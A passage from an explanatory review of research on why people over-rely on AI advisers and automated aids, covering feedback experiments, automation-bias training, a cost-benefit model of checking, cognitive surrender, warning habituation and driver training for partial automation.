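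Such a trial would also need far more people than any of these studies had. If participants varied as much as the students in the Estonian experiment, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point fall in over-reliance. Giving each person more cases would reduce that number. Researchers should repeat the test some months later, since the longest gap in any of these school studies is two days and a physician may use what she learned for years. To avoid denying anyone useful training, they could offer the AI course to the comparison group after the last test.

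## Do practice and feedback teach more than explanation?

Experiments suggest that accepting a wrong answer from an AI system and then seeing the right one can change people's behaviour where a warning alone does not. Someone who has read that chatbots invent facts can still accept an invented fact. If she then sees the right answer, she has direct evidence about that chatbot and about her own ability to check it. But people have to find out that the system was wrong, and what they learn may apply only to the kind of error they met.

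### Learning from an adviser's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from an AI adviser's record. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. In the first experiment, 123 students at an American university answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard, and the students got only 49% right.

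Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes per question. The researchers warned students that the adviser could be wrong and told them to think critically. After each conversation, students answered the question again and then learned the right answer.

The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. It argued for the right answer in all four, two or none of them, depending on the student's group. It agreed with the student's answer twice and disagreed twice, so students could not judge it by how often it took their side. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the student's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched.

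The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never learned the right answers. The third, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and made the last question much easier to get right. The last question in the first two experiments was one the student had been very unsure about, but in the third it was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer.

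| Students who adopted the adviser's answer in the last conversation | Feedback, adviser always right before | Feedback, adviser always wrong before | No feedback, adviser always right before | No feedback, adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student had been unsure (experiments 1 and 2) | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| Student had been confident and right (experiment 3) | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |

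With feedback, students followed an adviser with a good record much more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, they followed the one with the bad record more (48% versus 38%), but the difference was not significant.

Students without feedback could partly tell the adviser's right answers from its wrong ones. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. They rejected many false claims but did not become warier of the adviser that had made them. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

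Among students whose adviser had always been right, 67% of those who had received feedback followed its first false claim, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Every student in that 67% gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Feedback seems to have taught students how readily to follow this adviser, but there is no sign in the results that it taught them to recognise a wrong answer.

Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint with the adviser's answer, without any conversation. With feedback, they adopted the adviser's last answer 25% of the time if earlier hints had been right and 6% if earlier hints had been wrong. People can therefore learn from an adviser's record without arguments or rapport. Conversation made the adviser more persuasive whatever its record (42% overall, against 17% with only the hint).

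### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using adults recruited online. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all five conversations, they ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a person.

This doesn't show that people trust chatbots more than they trust experts. The human advisers were other participants, and the researchers told them which answer to argue for. In 48% of conversations, that answer was the opposite of their own. Their messages were also shorter, typically 56 characters compared with 237 for GPT-5. The researchers did not tell people which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those talking to GPT-5 guessed correctly.

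A good record made people more likely to adopt an adviser's answer only when the adviser was an AI. In the last conversation, people adopted the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right before, and 55% of the time if it had been right in half of the earlier conversations. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly. Human advisers who were right may not have improved their reputation if they explained their answers poorly. For example, one participant defended a true answer by claiming that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

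Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. In the fourth experiment, people adopted the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time when it disagreed with them in the first conversation. After the adviser had a perfect record, they did so 90% of the time, but the rise was not statistically significant. This comparison probably understates the gain, because the adviser's early claims were true more often than its last ones. In an unplanned analysis that corrected for this, a perfect record raised the figure from 74% to 90%.

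Participants in the experiments had only five short conversations, in one sitting, and earned nothing for being right. Real users may talk to a chatbot hundreds of times. The questions were also so hard that students had little knowledge to check the advice against, and the adviser was instructed to defend whatever answer it received. Without that instruction, a chatbot may abandon a wrong answer when the user objects. The large differences between groups are good evidence that feedback matters, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often people follow errors in everyday use.

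### Why ordinary use seldom provides feedback

In the experiments with feedback, students learned the truth immediately, from a source they had no reason to doubt. Jones and colleagues think this is probably rare outside a laboratory. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing errors. The results of financial or dietary advice can take years to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes besides the AI's advice. Some questions about history or relationships are never settled.

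Programming is an exception. If the AI invents a column name, the code stops within seconds, and the error message usually shows the programmer where it went wrong. But errors that don't stop the code produce no such message. If the AI averages the wrong column, the code will run and print a plausible number, and the programmer may come to trust the system's arithmetic because they have never seen an error message about it.

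People rarely find out whether a chatbot's advice on a contract was right. Suppose a freelance designer asks a chatbot whether a clause lets her client cancel a job without paying. The chatbot says it doesn't, and she signs. If the client never cancels, she won't find out whether the answer was right, but she may still count the job as a success for the chatbot. If he cancels a year later, they may settle for half the fee because neither wants to pay a lawyer. If she had doubted the answer and had the clause rewritten, she wouldn't have learned whether the original was safe.

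| Advice | What the user is likely to find out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't run | That it is wrong, and roughly where | Within seconds |
| Code that runs but miscalculates | Nothing, unless someone checks the result | Perhaps never |
| A plan for losing weight | Whether her weight changed, but not why | After months |
| The meaning of a contract clause | Nothing, unless there is a dispute | After years, or never |

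In fields where users don't normally find out whether an AI system's answers were right, they can create their own feedback. A designer who asks a chatbot legal questions could test it on a few that a lawyer has already answered for her. An employer could have an expert review 50 of the chatbot's answers and show staff which were wrong and why. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the review would find about five errors.

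Practice without feedback also didn't improve calibration in Ventura and colleagues' skin-lesion study. Even with feedback after every decision, participants in Erlei and colleagues' market didn't get significantly better at estimating how many systems were bad. They saw little of each system, whereas Jones and colleagues' students judged a single adviser that was often consistently right or wrong.

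People may also learn less from seeing a system succeed than from seeing someone fail. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake, even though the final schedule was always valid, but did not trust an AI assistant more when it visibly caught the mistake. They gave these ratings after a single session, so the study doesn't show whether they would have relied on the assistant more the next time.

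### Practice with failures

Human-factors researchers were comparing experience with explanation long before chatbots. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system and included 23 in the results. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and offered a diagnosis, which the students could check by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

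The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check. For half the students, the aid also failed during training, raising no alarm for two of ten faults. After each practice unit, the experimenter told students how well they had detected the faults. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then gave one false diagnosis. The comparison therefore comes close to directly testing a warning against the same warning plus experience.

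At the first missed fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice the problem, compared with 18% of those who had seen such failures in training. At the second, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned group had apparently learned from one real failure what the other group had learned in training. In a real control room, failing to notice that first fault could have serious consequences.

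The experience did not make students better at catching the false diagnosis, which 74% of all the students accepted. Both groups had checked only about 60% of the relevant readings before acting on earlier diagnoses. Learning that the aid's alarm could fail did not make students more suspicious of its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues summarise an experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the reverse. People who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm.

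This is the specificity that Lee and See described, in which trust is tied to a particular function. It is useful when only one function is unreliable, but it also means that trainees need to practice on each important kind of failure separately. For example, a lawyer who has caught a chatbot inventing court cases may start checking every citation but still not look for relevant cases that the chatbot left out.

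A later experiment with the same simulation showed that practice can reduce commission errors if it includes the right kind of failure, in this case a false diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) describes an experiment with 88 engineering students, half of whom received a false diagnosis at the start of the test session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before another false one. At the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted the false diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

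### Teaching people about automation bias

A trainer can explain how people tend to go wrong with automation instead of exposing them to failures. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work done with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. An automated aid signaled when to respond to gauges and map points, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. All the students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

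The researchers told one group of students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. They told a third group to check as well, but also taught them that people over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Out of six possible commission errors, the third group made an average of 2.59, compared with 3.84 for the first group and 3.31 for the second.

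Skitka concluded that teaching people about the bias worked but ordering them to check did not. The benefit of the teaching over ordinary instructions looks solid. Its advantage over the order to check (2.59 versus 3.31) is less certain, because chance could explain it given the wide spreads Skitka reports and only about 32 crews in each group. A screen prompt to "verify" each instruction made no difference, and neither did a second crew member. Even the group taught about the bias followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

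None of the training affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. In Skitka's other experiment with the simulator, having an aid greatly increased these errors. Students with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without one missed 0.18 of the same events.

The three experiments measured different things and used different kinds of failure:

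| Training | Checking | Commission errors | Omission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | 19.1 readings a minute between alarms, against 14.4; no extra checking of diagnoses | No difference | 18% against 80% at the first missed fault, no difference at the second |
| One early false diagnosis (*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*) | 97.4% of necessary readings, against 92.0% | 4.5% of students, against 20.4% | Not tested |
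| Teaching about automation bias (Skitka) | Not measured | 2.59 out of six, against 3.84 | No difference |

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes, more pessimistically, that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments are compatible with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since some people in every trained group still made errors. "Simple practice" also differs from practice in which the aid fails and the trainee finds out. But the experiments tested small groups of students, so the size of the benefit for working pilots or engineers is uncertain.

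Errors persist partly because checking a reading and noticing what it shows are different skills. In the 2012 experiment, 5 of the 11 students who accepted the final false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. A training programme that only counts checks would have rated these students as careful.

### Guided practice in the classroom

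*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether guided practice improves people's use of AI advice after the guidance ends. The trial included 480 second-year students in 24 classes at three vocational colleges in Chongqing, China. It randomly assigned whole classes to practise career decisions with an AI model, with a method called TRACE, with both or with neither. Each of the six teachers taught one class in each of these four groups.

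TRACE is a scaffold, a temporary support that teachers remove as students improve. It prompts students to define the decision, review the evidence and its uncertainty, assess the alternatives, clarify their criteria, and then act and update their judgement. The students had four weekly 45-minute sessions, with full prompts at first, then fewer, and finally only a brief cue.

Once they no longer had the TRACE scaffold, the students who had practised with AI judged ten prepared pieces of advice. Some were sound, while others contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or lacked necessary information. Students saw the same advice whether or not they had practised with TRACE, so the test can show whether the scaffold improved their reliance on advice. A response counted as appropriate reliance only if the student took a suitable action, reached a suitable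 judgement and explained it adequately.

Xiong registered the trial in August 2026, after it had finished. The registration contains no results, so it is still unclear whether the students relied on AI advice better once they lost the support.

TRACE gives students practice in justifying decisions, so they could score higher because they write better explanations, even if they accept just as much bad advice. The separate scores for action and judgement will help show whether this has happened, as will the counts of how often advice led students to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one. Missing students could also bias the comparison. Of the 120 students who had practised with both AI and TRACE, 114 took the test, compared with only 103 of the 120 who had practised with AI alone. If the absent students were the less motivated ones, the group without TRACE will look better than it should.

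### How long the effects last

None of these studies shows that training improves reliance in a way that lasts for months. Bahner and colleagues tested students on the same day the students experienced the failures, and Skitka tested students right after they received the instructions. In the study by Clerc and colleagues, the test came two days after the workshop. The Chongqing trial included a delayed test within about six weeks of the last session, but that test measured how well students made decisions without AI.

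The best evidence that lessons from practice last covers about two hours. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trust fell sharply after the aid made an early false diagnosis and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who had experienced the failure kept checking nearly all the necessary readings through four half-hour blocks, even as their trust recovered. A trainer who surveyed their trust at the end could have wrongly concluded that the lesson had worn off.

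The results for commission errors show less clearly how long the protection lasts. After the early failure, none of the 22 students who then saw 5 correct diagnoses accepted the final false one, compared with 2 of the 22 who saw 20. That difference is too small to show that the effect was fading.

Lessons about AI products can also become outdated while people still remember them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and colleagues had finished their experiments, so they had to use GPT-5 for the fourth. If people learn mainly about the failures they have met, practice with one model may leave them unprepared for the next. A lesson such as "check dates" would then stop being useful sooner than a habit of asking how an answer could be tested.

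### Practice with a system that rarely fails

Everyday use is also a kind of training, and using a reliable system can wrongly teach people that they don't need to check its output. If someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, she saves time and has a reason to skip the next one. The more reliable the system, the longer this can continue. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and a new user consults it 20 times. The chance that she meets no errors is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If she would notice only half of the errors, the chance that she notices none is about 90%.

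Some evidence fits this account. In another experiment in the 2012 paper, students working with a reliable aid gradually stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential. They still checked more than 90% of the essential ones, so they may have been sensibly saving effort. But in the experiment with the early failure, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row were not significantly more likely to accept a false one than students who had seen 5. A two-hour session may be too short to show how people behave after using a reliable system every day for a year.

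Jones and colleagues' results are more worrying. When students had learned that their adviser was right four times out of four, two thirds of them followed its advice to abandon a correct answer they had been confident about. Their trust was a reasonable response to the record, but four right answers are weak evidence of a low error rate. A system that is wrong 20% of the time would still get four out of four right about 41% of the time.

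Planted failures can counter this, both for drivers in a simulator and for office workers using a chatbot. An employer could plant errors in practice cases every few months and show staff afterwards which ones they accepted. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, staff may learn to reject good advice. The trainer could tell them the true error rate, or give them long practice sets in which errors are rare, though staff would then take longer to see each kind of error.

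## Why do people who know that an AI errs still follow its errors?

Someone can know that an AI system makes mistakes and still have a good reason not to check a particular answer, because checking takes time and most checks find nothing. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on p, the chance that the answer is wrong; q, the chance that the check finds the error; L, the loss the error would cause; and c, the cost of checking. A check pays if

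p × q × L > c

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot whether a parcel needs a customs form. The chatbot gets 5% of such questions wrong, and a mistake would cost her $100. Spending ten minutes on the customs website would catch 60% of these mistakes, but she values her time at $20 an hour, so the check costs $3.33. It saves her only $3.00 on average (0.05 × 0.6 × $100), so she is right to skip it even though she knows the chatbot's error rate.

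If the chatbot marks some answers as doubtful, and 30% of the marked answers are wrong, checking one saves an average of $18, so she should check. A warning about a specific answer can therefore change what a sensible user does when a general disclosure can't. If a general notice corrected her estimate of the overall error rate from 1% to 5%, the average saving from a check would rise from $0.60 to $3.00, and she still wouldn't check.

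Under this rule, a more accurate chatbot can also leave more errors in her work. If the chatbot were wrong 6% of the time, a check would be worth $3.60 and she would make it, so only 2.4% of the answers she used would be wrong. At 5%, she stops checking, and all the errors get through. She is slightly better off because she saves the cost of the checks, but she sends out about twice as many parcels with the wrong paperwork.

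### Effort, and who bears the loss

If people weigh effort in this way, they should follow fewer errors when the AI's answers are easier to check or mistakes have worse consequences. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested both predictions in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports the maze studies that *AI Watchdog* describes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. When the AI gave no explanations, people followed more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones, which were easier to solve unaided.

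Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest ones, where following the line was much easier than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") were tedious to follow and didn't reduce over-reliance. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the payment for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. The payment experiment is better evidence because every participant worked at both rates. Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited people for the written directions only after the first study, so they did not randomly assign participants to written or highlighted paths.

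A user who bears only part of the loss will check too little. If a mistake would cost the shop owner $10 and her customer $90, checking a doubtful answer saves her only 0.3 × 0.6 × $10 = $1.80. She won't spend $3.33 on the check, although it would save the two of them $18.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, work out the same problem for an employee and an institution. In their model, the employee gains the following from checking with effort s:

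(1 − pₐ) × φ(s) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] − C_v(s)

Here pₐ is the chance that the AI is right, and φ(s) is the chance that the check finds an error. The square brackets contain the value of correcting the error, which is the difference to the employee between success and failure (b + ℓ), multiplied by her chance of getting the task right herself (p_w), minus the cost of redoing it (C_w). The last term is the cost of the check. This is the simple rule with L written out. In the numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the institution, so some checks that would benefit the institution don't benefit her.

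The model assumes no bias, yet it predicts that some employees will hand over too much work and check too little. It also predicts sudden changes in behaviour, because a small difference in an employee's ability to find errors can determine whether she checks at all. These are mathematical results about an idealised worker, so they show that over-reliance doesn't require irrationality, but not how much of it is rational in practice.

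### People may be unable to check

People may follow an AI's wrong answers because they can't recognise the errors, even when they look for them. If so, expertise will help them, but more time and higher stakes won't.

Studies of doctors partly fit this prediction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the system a good reputation, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

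| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested a wrong rating, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got most of these mammograms wrong. The figures don't show how well each group would have done without the AI, so it is unclear which radiologists couldn't see the error and which could have seen it but deferred to the AI.

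*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, shows more clearly what experience adds. On its index of automation bias, a value above 1 means that the AI tended to mislead doctors towards a wrong diagnosis. The index was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years of experience. A second index, for keeping a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, was also lower for the experienced doctors, at 0.68 compared with 1.1 for the students. If the experienced doctors had only been warier of the AI, their second index would have been higher, so they were probably better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

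According to evidence cited in *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, expertise doesn't reliably protect people from following AI errors in routine tasks, where an expert could presumably find the error if she looked. Some users also have doubts that they can't resolve. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper suggests that these recommendations may have seemed plausible, saved effort or been hard to verify. It contrasts this result with a study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists working on images in their own specialty mostly relied on their own judgment.

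### Time pressure and workload

Under a deadline, time spent checking one answer is taken from other work. A heavy workload has the same effect. If an employee receives 60 AI drafts a day and needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all would take ten hours. Many organisations adopt AI to increase output, which leaves their staff with more to check. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an eight-month study of a US technology company where generative AI raised productivity but also brought mental fatigue and poorer decisions. It raises a similar worry about the pace of military targeting. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study about cancer care, some participants said that colleagues found it easier to click and move on than to verify a result.

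Experiments give limited support to the idea that people follow AI errors because they are short of time. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of pathologists, found that people under time pressure were generally less confident and relied more on the AI, but this finding rests on descriptive statistics. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make it more harmful, because participants' performance fell further than the time limit alone would explain. The paper notes that its way of simulating time pressure may have affected the result.

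### Cognitive surrender

People may also follow an AI system without considering whether to check it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender", in which a user adopts the AI's answer as her own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where someone hands a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking about the problem. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave propose that AI is a "System 3" outside the brain that can replace both.

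In three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Most participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification.

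In the first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 didn't. The second gave some participants a 30-second limit. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The table's figures for following answers cover only questions on which people consulted the assistant, which they did about half the time in the first two experiments.

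| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| Experiment 3, no incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% |
| Experiment 3, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% |

In the first experiment, people with the assistant scored 71.0% on questions where it was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77.0 out of 100, against 65.3), and their confidence did not fall significantly as it gave them more wrong answers.

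The rate of nearly 80% exaggerates the harm, however, because it includes people who had already reached the tempting wrong answer on their own. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. The assistant's wrong answers lowered participants' scores by 14.3 points, although people consulted it on only 52.8% of those questions. If the wrong answers affected only the people who consulted the assistant, those people lost about 27 right answers per 100 consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So in roughly two thirds of the cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

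The time limit did not make people follow more wrong answers. Its main effect was that people who rejected a wrong answer more often gave another wrong answer instead of the right one. In a combined analysis of all the experiments, people with 30 seconds rejected the assistant's wrong answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than people without a limit. A limit on the whole question also leaves less time to consult the assistant. In a workplace where advice appears automatically, a deadline would reduce only the time for checking it, so the effect there could be larger.

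Incentives and feedback together helped much more, raising the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed right answers slightly more often. These rates give a d′ of about 0.3 without incentives and feedback and 1.2 with them. Part of that gain probably reflects better puzzle-solving, since these participants also did better on the question they answered without the assistant. The experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Participants with feedback were the closest in these experiments to informed users, because they could see the assistant err, but they still followed more than half of its wrong answers.

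Probably not all of these people had stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender whenever someone consulted the assistant and gave its wrong answer. This would include a participant who read the justification carefully and found it convincing, as well as one who never read it. People who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, and people with higher scores on a short intelligence test followed fewer. The higher scorers may have reflected more, or they may have been better at spotting the mistake when they did.

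*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) offers evidence of deference that a wish to save effort explains less well. Participants in the experiment, who were paid according to the outcome, followed advice labelled as coming from an AI even when it contradicted both the information in front of them and their own assessment. This often harmed them as well as other people, so they can't have ignored the contradiction only because others would bear the loss.

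### Do warnings wear off?

Habituation means responding less to something as it recurs. If it explains why informed users follow an AI's errors, a warning should work at first and then lose its effect, and redesigning the warning should restore some of that effect. Direct evidence is hard to find. Most experiments with AI disclaimers last a single session and compare people who saw a warning with people who didn't, instead of following the same people through hundreds of warnings.

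The closest evidence concerns false alarms. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about software that flags brain bleeds, found that many radiologists saw its false alerts as a major practical barrier. The paper links this to earlier research in which repeated false alerts made users less sensitive to them. However, an alarm about a patient differs from a notice about a chatbot, and a survey of perceptions can't show whether radiologists' responses weakened over time.

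People can also stop responding to a warning because they have learned that it carries no information. A user who has read a permanent notice learns nothing from seeing it again, so ignoring it would be sensible, and a brighter colour would have little lasting effect. A notice that appeared only on doubtful answers would remain useful, unless people became habituated to accurate warnings too.

Researchers could test whether people stop responding to warnings because of habituation or learning by showing them 200 answers over several weeks. One group would see a warning on every answer, and the other would see warnings only on doubtful answers. Habituation would be the more likely cause if both groups stopped responding at the same rate, while learning would be more likely if only the first group stopped.

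### Scrutiny in real conversations

In laboratory experiments, people get a task and usually an obvious moment to check the AI's answer. Biswas and Lin collected replies that users sent to AI systems outside experiments. The replies came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had shared publicly, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their chats collected. In 28.7% of the replies, users questioned an answer, either by asking for evidence or confirmation ("checking") or by disputing it ("challenging").

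Chatbots often made answers sound well supported without making them easy to check. In 31.9% of the exchanges, the answer appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Biswas and Lin identified these appeals using a list of phrases, which also matched some unrelated wording. After correcting for this, there were still about 16 appeals for every address. To verify most of these claims, users would have had to find the sources themselves.

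Expressions of uncertainty were only weakly associated with checking. After an answer that expressed doubt, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high as after other answers. That doesn't measure the effect of the wording, because a chatbot may express more doubt about harder questions. Scrutiny also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. This tenth included 14.0% of the longer conversations about technical help but 5.2% of those about writing, perhaps because users quickly see when a program fails.

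People who had just questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of this pattern came from differences between conversations, such as their subject or the person asking. When Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, the link nearly disappeared among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges and was small in longer ones. The pattern is therefore little evidence that finding a problem makes users more careful.

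The records miss any checks made outside the chat. They also don't show which answers were wrong or what the user finally did, so they can't measure over-reliance. A question like "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the user is asking the same system to check its own answer. The language model's classifications are also somewhat uncertain. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many cases the model had missed.

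There is even less evidence about important decisions. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that most of the studies it discusses measure what people intend to do, are willing to do or say they do. Few observe people making an important decision by accepting an AI's answer with little independent checking.

### Is it irrational to follow a system that is usually right?

Vasconcelos and colleagues call over-reliance a strategic choice, and Shaw and Nave accept that even cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". The case for this view is strong when a system is very accurate. Someone who copies every answer from a system that is right 99% of the time has an over-reliance rate of 100%, because she follows every error. If she can't tell which answers are wrong, and checking takes more effort than it is worth, she could hardly do better. We therefore can't establish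 a bias from over-reliance rates alone.

Even though the assistant in Shaw and Nave's first experiment was wrong about half the time, access to it did not lower people's overall scores, which averaged about 51% with it and 45.8% without. The stakes were also tiny. In the third experiment, a participant who thought the assistant had a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and was certain she could correct any error, could expect to gain less than 7 cents by checking, plus a better chance in the lottery. Skipping that check is weak evidence of how she would treat a contract or a drug dose.

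But people in these experiments also misjudged how well they were doing. Access to the assistant raised their confidence by 11.7 points but their accuracy by only about 5. A user who overestimates her accuracy will underestimate the chance of an error (p) and skip checks that would have been worthwhile. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly separates the decision to use an AI from the belief behind it. Using an AI more when one judges it more accurate is rational, but people's judgements of its accuracy often lag behind its true performance, so a reasonable decision can rest on a mistaken belief. The reliance that Klingbeil and colleagues found is harder to excuse, since participants already had the contrary information.

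The two accounts predict different results when researchers change one thing at a time:

| Change | If people weigh costs and benefits | If they defer out of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss from an error | They check more | They check about as often as before |
| Put proof of the error beside the answer | Almost nobody follows it | Many still follow it |
| Make someone else bear the loss | They check less, unless they care about that person | They check about as often as before |
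| Present the same advice, with the same record, as human | They follow it equally | They follow it less |

The maze studies support the first account on loss and proof. Klingbeil and colleagues' findings support the second on proof, and on whether the label "AI" makes people follow advice. The difference may depend on how obvious the contradiction is. A blue line through a wall is plainly an error, but someone weighing her own judgement against an AI's advice can reasonably suspect that she is the one mistaken.

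A better test would record the quantities in the checking rule for each person and each answer. Before people decided whether to check, researchers would ask how likely they thought an error was. They would also measure how often the same people found errors when told to look and how long it took, and they would set the loss from a missed error themselves. Someone who skips checks that are worthwhile by her own estimates is showing a bias. If the checks are worthwhile only at the true error rate, she has a mistaken belief, which accurate disclosure could correct. If they aren't worthwhile even then, telling her again that the system makes mistakes won't change what she does, though making checks quicker or having her bear more of the loss might.

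## Are drivers who have been taught about partial automation safer?

Partial driving automation, which the engineering association SAE International calls Level 2, steers and controls speed at the same time. It usually combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead, with lane centring. The driver must watch the road throughout, spot anything the system can't handle and take over in time, because a car that steers wrongly can leave its lane within seconds. Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, stress that the driver remains responsible for the vehicle's safety even while the system is steering. Only cars at Level 3 or above drive themselves under some conditions, so that the driver may look away.

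Drivers using partial automation may need to step in often. In 2022, AAA, the American motoring association, reported road tests of five Level 2 systems in which problems such as drifting out of the lane or failing to slow down occurred about once every 8 miles (cited in Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025, *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*). Newer systems may do better.

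Teaching drivers about these limits nearly always improves their scores on knowledge tests. The evidence that it improves their driving is much weaker and comes from simulators and short supervised drives, not crash records.

### What drivers learn

Carmakers describe the limits of their systems mainly in owner's manuals. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the manuals of 12 carmakers and found that they described the same functions inconsistently. Adaptive cruise control was also called Dynamic Radar Cruise Control, Distronic Plus and Smart Cruise Control, and the speed at which it could be switched on ranged from 25 to 45 mph. A driver who has learned one car's limits may therefore misjudge those of a rented one.

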